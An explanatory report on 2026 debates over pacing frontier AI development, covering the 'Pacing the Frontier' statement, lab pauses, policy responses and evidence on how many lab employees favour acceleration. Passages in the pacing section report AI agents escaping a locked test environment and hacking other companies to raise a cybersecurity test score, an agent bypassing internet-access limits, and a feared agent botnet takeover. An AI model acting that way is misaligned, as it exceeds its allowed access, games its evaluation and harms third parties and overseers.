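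Leading the Future may not need many reliable allies to prevent strict federal rules. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators are enough to block it. The same rule makes it hard to pass the pre-emption law the group has campaigned for, and without that law states can keep regulating AI.

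## The calls to slow down in 2026 and who rejected them

In September 2026, while Leading the Future was still campaigning against candidates who wanted strict AI rules, the heads of four leading labs said AI should advance more slowly. They called this "pacing", or deliberately controlling how fast frontier AI is developed. The idea had spread through the labs over the summer, mainly because of an accident at OpenAI.

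On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment. They had hacked into at least two other companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had similar but less serious incidents. Altman said the OpenAI incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

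The labs had started to change their positions on the pace of AI development before the accident. In June, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. The same month, OpenAI wrote in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group".

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July more than a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and smaller labs published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development, also called recursive self-improvement, means using AI systems to build the next ones. The signatories warned that it could speed up progress until nobody understood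 or controlled the results.

The AI workers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They also did not mention extinction, name the tools they wanted, or say who would decide when to use them.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the letter's vagueness was sensible, because people who disagreed about the danger could all sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he also quotes a harsher view from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares objected to the opening line, that AI could create a much better future but that this "is not guaranteed". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close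 it at once.

Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* finds three claims in the statement: that the labs are close to automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that being able to slow it down is a good way to deal with the danger. An accelerationist can accept the first claim and reject the other two. Mowshowitz suspects that many opponents don't really accept the first. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* he writes that the "fast" progress they want is very fast by historical standards but much slower than they would get if AI took over the research.

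Some enthusiasts signed. Vie McCoy of OpenAI told her "accelerationist followers" that she stood with them "on the side of eliminating death and disease" and would fight to keep a pause from lasting forever. Dean Ball, who had helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan and now worked at OpenAI, said it would be negligent to have no plan for slowing down. Stephen McAleer, who had once written that he "kinda" missed the days before OpenAI knew how to create superintelligence, also signed, as an Anthropic employee.

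Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, so it was not a staff revolt. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was the only conspicuous absence.

In early September, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws told the labs to set up a pacing agreement among themselves immediately, in a letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website. The labs were waiting for government, but the legislators didn't think the labs needed to wait.

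### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had signed the July statement, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Six weeks later, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic "is acting responsibly."

Coxon said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought nobody else would be as careful. His criticism of Anthropic's staff is an objection to the company's whole strategy. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or call for different conditions.

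Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied: "Jacob is correct here—we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He agreed with Coxon only about the danger. He also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best", though it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, as adding that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

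Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had similarly written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Dario Amodei joined them in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of agents could go wrong together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

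He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab lets independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

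Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei did not want to halt training, and said progress would "still seem fast".

His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he knows the argument against delay from personal experience. He still thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers now have models worth studying. He saw little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, since studying that year's models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". Bostrom also preferred to pause only once researchers had advanced systems to examine.

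### Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Zuckerberg

Three competitors supported Amodei the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk responded first, writing "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman followed with "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." That evening, Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", but that the details needed work.

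Altman, Hassabis and Musk had agreed to different things. Altman promised that OpenAI would also take in independent evaluators, which outsiders could verify. Hassabis endorsed a general direction. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back only public releases would leave out most of what Amodei was asking for, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, and a company can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

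ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that three days after the essay, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model. His example shows that one company can hold back a product it thinks unsafe, but such a delay does not stop a less careful competitor from releasing one.

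### The accelerationists' objections

David Sacks responded to Amodei's essay by challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for a law to require it. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He and other technology investors also argued that China would catch up.

Jensen Huang became one of the industry's leading voices against a slowdown, according to Texas Public Radio. He considered the technology powerful, and Axios reports that he was openly talking about the arrival of artificial general intelligence that month. In January he had complained that a "doomer narrative" was scaring off the investment that would make AI safer. Marc Andreessen had opposed any slowdown in his 2023 manifesto, arguing that delay causes deaths.

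Other critics distrusted the labs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on ever larger models might not be the labs' best sales pitch anyway. Alex Bores noted that technology companies often say one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory audit proposals in several states.

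### Trump's refusal and the White House accord

The administration had decided against a pause before Amodei published. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause, because the Chinese won't pause." Trump then rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted by the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman responded indirectly by raising the prospect of a Nobel Peace Prize. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism."

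Amodei had partly accepted Bessent's point, writing that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Unlike Bessent, who wanted to keep the whole lead, Amodei wanted to use some of it for safety. China didn't welcome the plan either, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had also argued for keeping advanced chips from China, so Chinese officials had reason to doubt he was offering them an equal partnership.

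On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court could enforce it. Amodei later said the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It did not commit anyone to a slower pace, which is presumably why Nvidia could sign it while Huang was arguing against a slowdown.

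### Why a lab might not slow down alone

A lab can want every company to slow down and still refuse to go first. Axios compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose that two labs must each choose whether to slow or race, and that each scores the outcome from 0 to 4. One lab's scores might be:

| | The other lab slows | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
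| This lab slows | 3 | 0 |
| This lab races | 4 | 1 |

Each lab scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1. They would each get 3 if both slowed down. A promise to slow down doesn't help, because each lab would do better by breaking it, so they would need a law with penalties.

But the score of 4 assumes that a lab would be delighted to race ahead alone. Someone who thinks, as Hubinger does, that AI may well kill everybody might give that outcome only 2. A lab run by such a person does best to slow down if the other lab slows too, and to race only if the other lab races. It mainly needs proof that its competitors have slowed, and embedded evaluators could supply some of it. How much a voluntary agreement can achieve therefore depends on how seriously the people in charge take the danger.

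Evaluators inside American companies would not learn what Chinese companies are doing. Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, even if safety is their only motive. This is one reason Amodei wants the government involved in his second step.

### The labs' own pauses

Several labs slowed down anyway. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). UA.News covered Anthropic's November delay in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

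| Lab | What it stopped | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Trial-and-error training of models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned training run of that kind | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | Several weeks for the training | Its own agents' incidents |
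| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it had better safeguards | An agent got past limits on internet access |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment |

If the dilemma were as strict as the labs say, none of these pauses would have happened. The first four are fairly easy to explain, though, because each followed an accident. A company whose agents break into other firms has selfish reasons to stop and fix them, whatever its competitors do. OpenAI also kept competing. It released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, on 3 September, and had begun training a much more powerful one on 28 August. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared that month to a motor race under a yellow flag, but noted that the labs, unlike the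 drivers, had no formal agreement to slow down.

Anthropic's November delay is better evidence that a lab will slow down on its own. Amodei said no incident had caused it. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest competitor, it gave up half its lead. It announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when bad news about growth could have been expensive. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and compliance. Smaller research projects continued, so its technology was delayed by less than six weeks.

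The delay also partly meets Sacks's dare, although Amodei asked Congress for legislation on the day he announced the delay. A company that wanted rules only to hold others back would have had little reason to impose a delay on itself first.

These pauses suggest that a lab will slow down on its own for a few weeks, particularly after a scare or when it is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead. Amodei thinks safety research needs an extra year or two, and no lab has offered to slow down for nearly that long.

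### Rao's accelerationist case for pacing

The writer Venkatesh Rao (2026) argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that people who want AI quickly should support pacing. His slogan, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a saying from military training, where a soldier who rushes to reload fumbles and has to start again.

The slogan holds for AI if pacing prevents more delay, on average, than it causes. If pacing delays advanced AI by one year, and a serious accident would lead governments to ban development for three, pacing has to lower the chance of such an accident by more than 33 percentage points to bring AI sooner. If the ban would last ten years, a reduction of more than ten points would be enough. The events of 2026 give the argument some support, since OpenAI lost weeks of training to the Hugging Face attack, which also helped to turn politicians against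 the industry. But the accidents so far have delayed AI by much less than a year, so an accelerationist would have to expect a far worse one to think pacing is faster.

The best objection to slowing down AI is that slow progress may not be smooth. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the objection that faster work on AI now might make progress steadier, and that steadiness might matter more for safety than extra time. Bostrom's warning that AI might advance suddenly when a pause ends supports this argument against a long halt. It is a weaker argument against short waits between one model and the next, because they leave less time for chips and algorithms to improve.

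Rao's argument also can't replace the safety argument for pacing. Someone who supports pacing only because it prevents a backlash would have no reason to keep supporting it once a backlash became unlikely, even if the AI were still dangerous.

### October to December 2026

Anthropic continued to support pacing, and its proposals became more specific. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

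Under the speed limit, a lab would have to study a new frontier model for 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its new models this way, except for safety research. Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead if each delayed the next model by its full length. The lead should shrink by less than that, because people and older models could continue the research during each wait.

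Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complaining that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the off switch. A fixed waiting period leaves officials less discretion than a general power to stop research would, but the right to extend it restores some of that discretion. Amodei would need to say how many extensions an agency could impose and who could overrule it.

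OpenAI also stayed broadly in favour. Within hours of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Brockman's support was a notable change because he had been one of Leading the Future's main backers.

The promise about evaluators has held up less well. Anthropic has begun working with them, but Mowshowitz wrote on 2 December, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the labs were not giving them the full access that employees have, partly to protect the companies' intellectual property. Without that access, outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a lab had slowed down.

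Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker counts four in the Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, just before Anthropic announced its delay. Hassabis had never promised to hold any of them back. The second step of Amodei's plan, a common limit for all the labs, was still a proposal at the end of November.

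## How many lab employees hold accelerationist views

Nobody seems to have published a representative survey asking frontier lab staff how fast AI should advance, so estimates have to rely on surveys of other researchers, signatures on an open letter and records of political donations. All three leave out most lab employees, and nobody collected them to count accelerationists.

The answer also depends on who counts as an accelerationist. A broad count would include everyone who says AI should be developed as quickly as possible. A strict count would include only those who would also reject a slowdown under any conditions, which is closer to what effective accelerationists believe. Many people could fit only the broad definition, because "as quickly as possible" can mean "as quickly as safety permits".

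### The University College London survey

University College London asked the most relevant survey question. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 29% of the 4,260 researchers surveyed wanted AI developed as quickly as possible and about 40% did not. The remaining 30% or so took neither side. The team published its first report, *Visions, values, voices*, in March 2025 and described its methods more fully a year later.

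For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) searched arXiv, a website where scientists share research before journals review it. They found 165,226 people who had written AI papers posted there from January 2020 to February 2024, picked 99,516 at random and emailed them in June 2024. One statement they asked people to agree or disagree with was "AI should be developed as quickly as possible".

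O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 usable responses came from 4.3% of the people they invited. They acknowledge that people who answer such surveys are unlikely to be typical.

Few of the respondents can have worked at frontier labs. About 77% were at universities or research organisations, and the other 23%, or about 980 people, were in industry or government. The published results don't show how many of them worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or any other lab. The sample also left out lab employees who hadn't recently posted a paper, which probably includes most of the engineers, salespeople and managers.

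The published results don't compare industry with universities on the question about speed either. The overall figure of 29% is almost no help in estimating how many people in industry agreed. About 1,235 of the 4,260 respondents agreed with the statement, and they could include all 980 respondents outside universities and 8% of the academics, or none of the 980 and 38% of the academics.

Two other results are weak evidence about lab employees. Respondents who worked for companies were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. The 51% of respondents who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. People who work at companies founded to build artificial general intelligence probably agree that it is coming, so support for fast development may be higher at the labs than the 29% in the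 survey.

But the same people were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who didn't think it inevitable). Lab staff might therefore be both keener on speed and more worried about these risks than other researchers. The survey is also old, having closed in July 2024, before the first reasoning models came out and two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

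### Other surveys of researchers

Other surveys have smaller samples and the same gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

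Only 3% of the University College London respondents named existential risk when asked what worried them most. The two results are compatible, since someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. But each result on its own gives a very different impression of what researchers think.

Question wording also affects how much support people express for rapid AI development. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Respondents had to choose between designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits and pursuing artificial general intelligence directly, and only 23% chose the direct pursuit. A question that mentions no downside to moving fast will probably attract more support.

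*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts about their beliefs and stated that nobody had previously studied systematically how those beliefs fit together. None of these surveys gives separate results for frontier lab staff on how fast AI should be developed.

### Signatures on "Pacing the Frontier"

The July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" is better evidence in one respect, because nearly everyone who signed worked at a lab. The list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, when akrolsmir saved it on 28 July. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the same total.

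Working out what share of each company signed requires headcounts from about the same date. The AI researcher Andrew Trask took some from LinkedIn that day, and Mowshowitz reproduces them:

| Company | Signatories, 28 July | Staff according to LinkedIn | Share who had signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (DeepMind only) | 1.9% |
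| Meta | 62 | No figure | Unknown |

Trask's own percentages for Anthropic and OpenAI are slightly higher. He searched the web page for each company's name, which may also have counted mentions in the comments. People were also still signing that evening.

The headcounts are a bigger problem. LinkedIn relies on what people put in their profiles, so its counts can include contractors and people who have left, which would make the share of staff who signed look too small. If OpenAI had 7,000 employees, 4.7% of them had signed. If LinkedIn's headcount for DeepMind is right, less than 1.9% of its staff signed, because some of the 191 Google signatories worked elsewhere in the company, including a security chief at Google Cloud.

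The list grew to 1,324 names by 2 August, according to Willison, and Fortune (2026) still put it at just over 1,300 in September. Almost everyone who signed did so within a week. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, since far more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed. An engineer who had never met the organisers might not have heard about the statement until it was in the news.

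### What the signatories believed

Someone who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible this year could still sign the statement as a precaution, because it didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Vie McCoy, the OpenAI employee who reassured her "accelerationist followers", wrote that she was "not in favor of stopping".

Seventy signatories left public comments, and they disagree on many points. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's project "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development.

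Others were much closer to the people who rejected a slowdown. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wrote that the United States should "avoid slowing development while competitors continue to advance". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a rushed reaction to a crisis. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "a bit of a conflicted" one because he was wary of regulatory capture and of governments using such powerful technology.

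Only 6% of signatories left a comment, so the comments can't show how common each opinion was. But they do show that not everyone who signed wants AI to slow down.

The views of people who didn't sign are even harder to infer. Some may have been accelerationists. Others may have thought the statement too weak, been afraid of annoying their managers, disliked petitions, or had no opinion. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis are missing from the saved list, but Hassabis had already supported a pause on certain conditions, and according to Axios, Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI.

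### Safety researchers and other staff

The list gives limited support to the idea that safety teams want to slow down while the people who build the models want to hurry. Of the 51 Meta employees who signed under their own names, 42 gave a job title, and 14 of those titles, or a third, were in safety or security. Safety and security surely employ a much smaller share of Meta's staff.

Some signatories work on making models more capable. Nicholas Joseph leads Anthropic's work on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model. He wrote that AI had significantly increased his team's rate of progress and that it seemed "prudent to have the ability to slow down deliberately". Six of the OpenAI signatories also gave job titles in pretraining. Other signatories included recruiters, account executives and a labor economist.

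Nobody can use these signatures to calculate what percentage of employees in each type of job signed. Most of the Anthropic and OpenAI signatories gave either no title or "Member of Technical Staff", which both companies use for many kinds of researcher and engineer. The labs also don't publish how many people they employ in each role.

### Political donations

Donations cost money, so they are a more serious commitment than a signature. They are also public. Mission Local went through federal records from January 2025 to June 2026 and found these gifts to people and groups on either side of the argument over AI regulation:

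| Recipient | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (for regulation) | 45 donors, $254,000 | 16 donors, $86,000 | None reported |
| Scott Wiener (for regulation) | 34 donors, about $200,000 | 17 donors, $93,000 | 4 donors, $19,000 |
| Public First (for regulation) | 5 staff, $2.2 million; Dario Amodei, $1 million | None reported | 1 donor, $250,000 |
| Dream NYC (for Bores) | 1 donor, $790,000 | 1 donor, $200,000 | None reported |
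| Guardrails Alliance (for regulation) | None reported | 2 donors, $205,000 | None reported |
| Leading the Future (against strict rules) | None reported | Greg Brockman, $12.5 million | None reported |

Measured in dollars, OpenAI employees look overwhelmingly opposed to strict regulation. Measured in donors, they look overwhelmingly in favour of it, because Brockman, the company's president, is the only OpenAI employee in these records who gave to Leading the Future. (His wife gave the same amount, but she isn't an employee.)

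One person can greatly distort a total of employee donations. Transformer's table of donations by OpenAI employees, copied on 4 June 2026, adds up to $12.6 million, but only $103,550 without Brockman. Eleven people gave that $103,550, and all but $500 of it went to Bores and Wiener.

Even without Brockman's donations, the money comes from very few people. Fearn reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI research engineer, gave at least $428,000 to two super PACs and three candidates, about two-thirds of the pro-regulation donations she records from OpenAI staff. At Anthropic, excluding Amodei, six people gave about 87% of the staff total.

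The number of donors is therefore the better measure, though few employees donated. Many people probably gave to both Bores and Wiener, so adding the rows would count them twice. Anthropic had between 45 and 86 pro-regulation donors, including Amodei, or 0.8% to 1.5% of its LinkedIn headcount. OpenAI had between 17 and 36, or 0.2% to 0.3%.

Many employees couldn't legally have donated to American campaigns, because the labs recruit from all over the world and foreign citizens may not donate unless they are permanent residents. Small donations are also easy to miss, because campaigns usually don't have to name donors who have given $200 or less.

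At least seven of the eleven OpenAI donors in Transformer's table also signed "Pacing the Frontier", as did Cerón Uribe, so the two sources are mostly evidence about the same small group of committed people. One of the eleven, Todor Markov, signed as an Anthropic employee, so the donation records don't exactly match a company's current staff either.

### Why the published totals differ

News reports give many different figures for OpenAI's donations. They are mostly consistent once it is clear what each one counts:

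| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $12.6 million | All gifts from OpenAI employees in Transformer's table of 4 June, including $12.5 million from Brockman |
| $25 million | What Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future |
| $50 million (Mission Local) | The same $25 million, plus $25 million they gave to the pro-Trump group MAGA Inc. |
| $50 million (Fearn) | What the couple had committed to the Leading the Future network, including the $25 million they had given by the end of June |
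| $103,050 | Staff gifts to Bores and Wiener in Transformer's table of 4 June |
| $179,000 | Staff gifts to Bores and Wiener in records to the end of June |
| About $220,000 | Staff gifts to Bores, Wiener and a third candidate, Manny Rutinel, reported in mid-July |
| $205,000 | Gifts to Guardrails Alliance from two employees, in federal filings |
| Over $215,000 | The same, plus gifts from five more employees that Guardrails Alliance disclosed to WIRED |

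The two $50 million figures are the easiest to confuse. A reader who mistook them for the same money would think the Brockmans gave Leading the Future twice as much as they did.

### The lowest and highest possible shares at OpenAI

All this evidence can be combined into a range for one company. Let *s* be the share of employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", *a* the share of signatories who are accelerationists, and *b* the share of everyone else who are. Then

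accelerationist share = s × a + (1 − s) × b

At OpenAI, 3.2% of employees signed (*s*). Even if no accelerationist would ever sign, making *a* zero, the share of accelerationists in the whole company could be anywhere from 0 to 96.8%, because nobody has measured *b*, the share among employees who didn't sign.

A handful of employees have publicly shown sympathy for e/acc, so the true minimum is a little above zero. Adding the donors would lower the maximum only to 96.5%, even if there were 36 of them and none had signed. A better headcount wouldn't change the maximum much either, since it would still be 95.3% with 7,000 employees instead of 10,473. If some signatories are accelerationists, as the comments suggest, the maximum goes back up towards 100%.

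The range is wide because its width equals the share of employees whose opinions are unknown. This evidence is compatible with The Free Press's thinly sourced claim that almost all of the employees who threatened to quit in 2023 had "the e/acc mindset", and also with the claim that hardly anyone at OpenAI has it.

Narrowing the range requires guessing *b*. If the employees who didn't sign agreed with "as quickly as possible" at the same 29% rate as the University College London respondents, the share for all of OpenAI would be about 28%. Half that rate would give 14%, and double would give 56%. These guesses still span more than 40 points, and they apply to the broad definition. The share under the strict definition should be lower, because some people who want speed would accept a slowdown under the right conditions.

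### Comparing the companies

Anthropic's staff were three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign the statement and about five times as likely to give to Bores. This probably reflects a real difference, since people who left OpenAI over safety founded Anthropic and many others have followed them.

Part of the gap may exist because taking part was easier at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Amodei signed the statement and donated to the same side as his employees, so Anthropic engineers who did likewise were agreeing with their CEO, while an OpenAI engineer who donated to Bores was opposing the company's president. The same pressure could also affect accelerationists, since someone at Anthropic who thought the fear of AI was overblown would have had good reason to keep quiet about it in 2026.

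A company with more safety-minded staff doesn't necessarily have fewer accelerationists. Suppose 30% of one lab's employees want to slow down and 20% want to speed up, while at another lab each group makes up 10%. The first lab has more of both because fewer of its employees are undecided. Signatures and donations would show only that it had more people who wanted to slow down. Employees had no way to sign against the statement, and nobody seems to have organised a rival letter for lab staff who want AI to go faster.

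xAI is the hardest lab to place. It was conspicuously missing from the statement, and Mission Local gives no figures for its employees. They may be unusually keen on speed, or nobody may have asked them.

### A survey that could settle it

A good survey would start with complete staff lists from the labs. An independent polling organisation would draw a random sample from each list, with enough safety researchers, other researchers, engineers and commercial staff to compare the groups. The companies would never see who had answered or what anyone had said, because employees might otherwise give the answer they thought their chief executive wanted.

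The questions should separate the beliefs that people lump together as accelerationism:

1. Over the next two years, should the most capable AI advance much faster than now, somewhat faster, at the same pace, somewhat slower or much slower?
2. Would you support a one-year delay if every leading lab in the world had to observe it? What if it covered only American labs?
3. How much would a one-year delay have to reduce the risk of human extinction for you to support it? (Any amount, 0.1 percentage points, 1 point, 10 points, or no amount would be enough.)
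4. Should your company hold back a finished model if its safety tests are inconclusive and a competitor is about to release a similar one?
5. Do you consider yourself an effective accelerationist?

The pollsters should define "accelerationist" before they see any answers. A strict definition could include only people who want faster progress in the first question and reject every delay in the second and third. Someone who wants faster progress but would accept one of those delays would be a conditional optimist. It would also help to show a random half of the sample the University College London statement before anything else, to compare lab staff with the 29%.

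About 385 answers from each company would give a margin of error of five percentage points, or seven for a comparison between two companies. The harder task is getting people to reply. If 60% of a sample answered and 30% of those were accelerationists, the share in the whole sample could be anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on whether none or all of those who didn't answer were accelerationists.

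Pollsters could reduce this problem by following up with some of the people who didn't reply. Suppose they invited 640 employees at one lab and 384 answered. They could pick 64 of the other 256 at random, telephone them and pay them for their time. If 50 of the 64 then answered, the share of the sample with unknown opinions would fall from 40% to about 9%. The margin of error would be larger, because those 50 people would represent a much larger group, but the range of possible results would be far narrower.

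Some employees might hide an unpopular opinion even in a confidential survey. Pollsters can get around this by showing half of the sample four harmless statements and asking only how many of them each person agrees with. The other half sees the same four plus "Nobody should place limits on the speed of AI development". If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 20% of people agree with the extra statement, and pollsters can estimate this without anyone having to admit it. With 1,155 answers from three labs combined, the margin of error would be roughly 12 points, so pollsters could use this method to check the direct questions but not to replace them.

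The labs would have to agree to all this, and they may not want competitors or Congress to read the results. Without their help, a pollster could write to a random sample of lab employees on LinkedIn. But if only 4% replied, as in the University College London survey, the possible range for the share with accelerationist views would still be about 96 percentage points wide, because the views of everyone else would be unknown.
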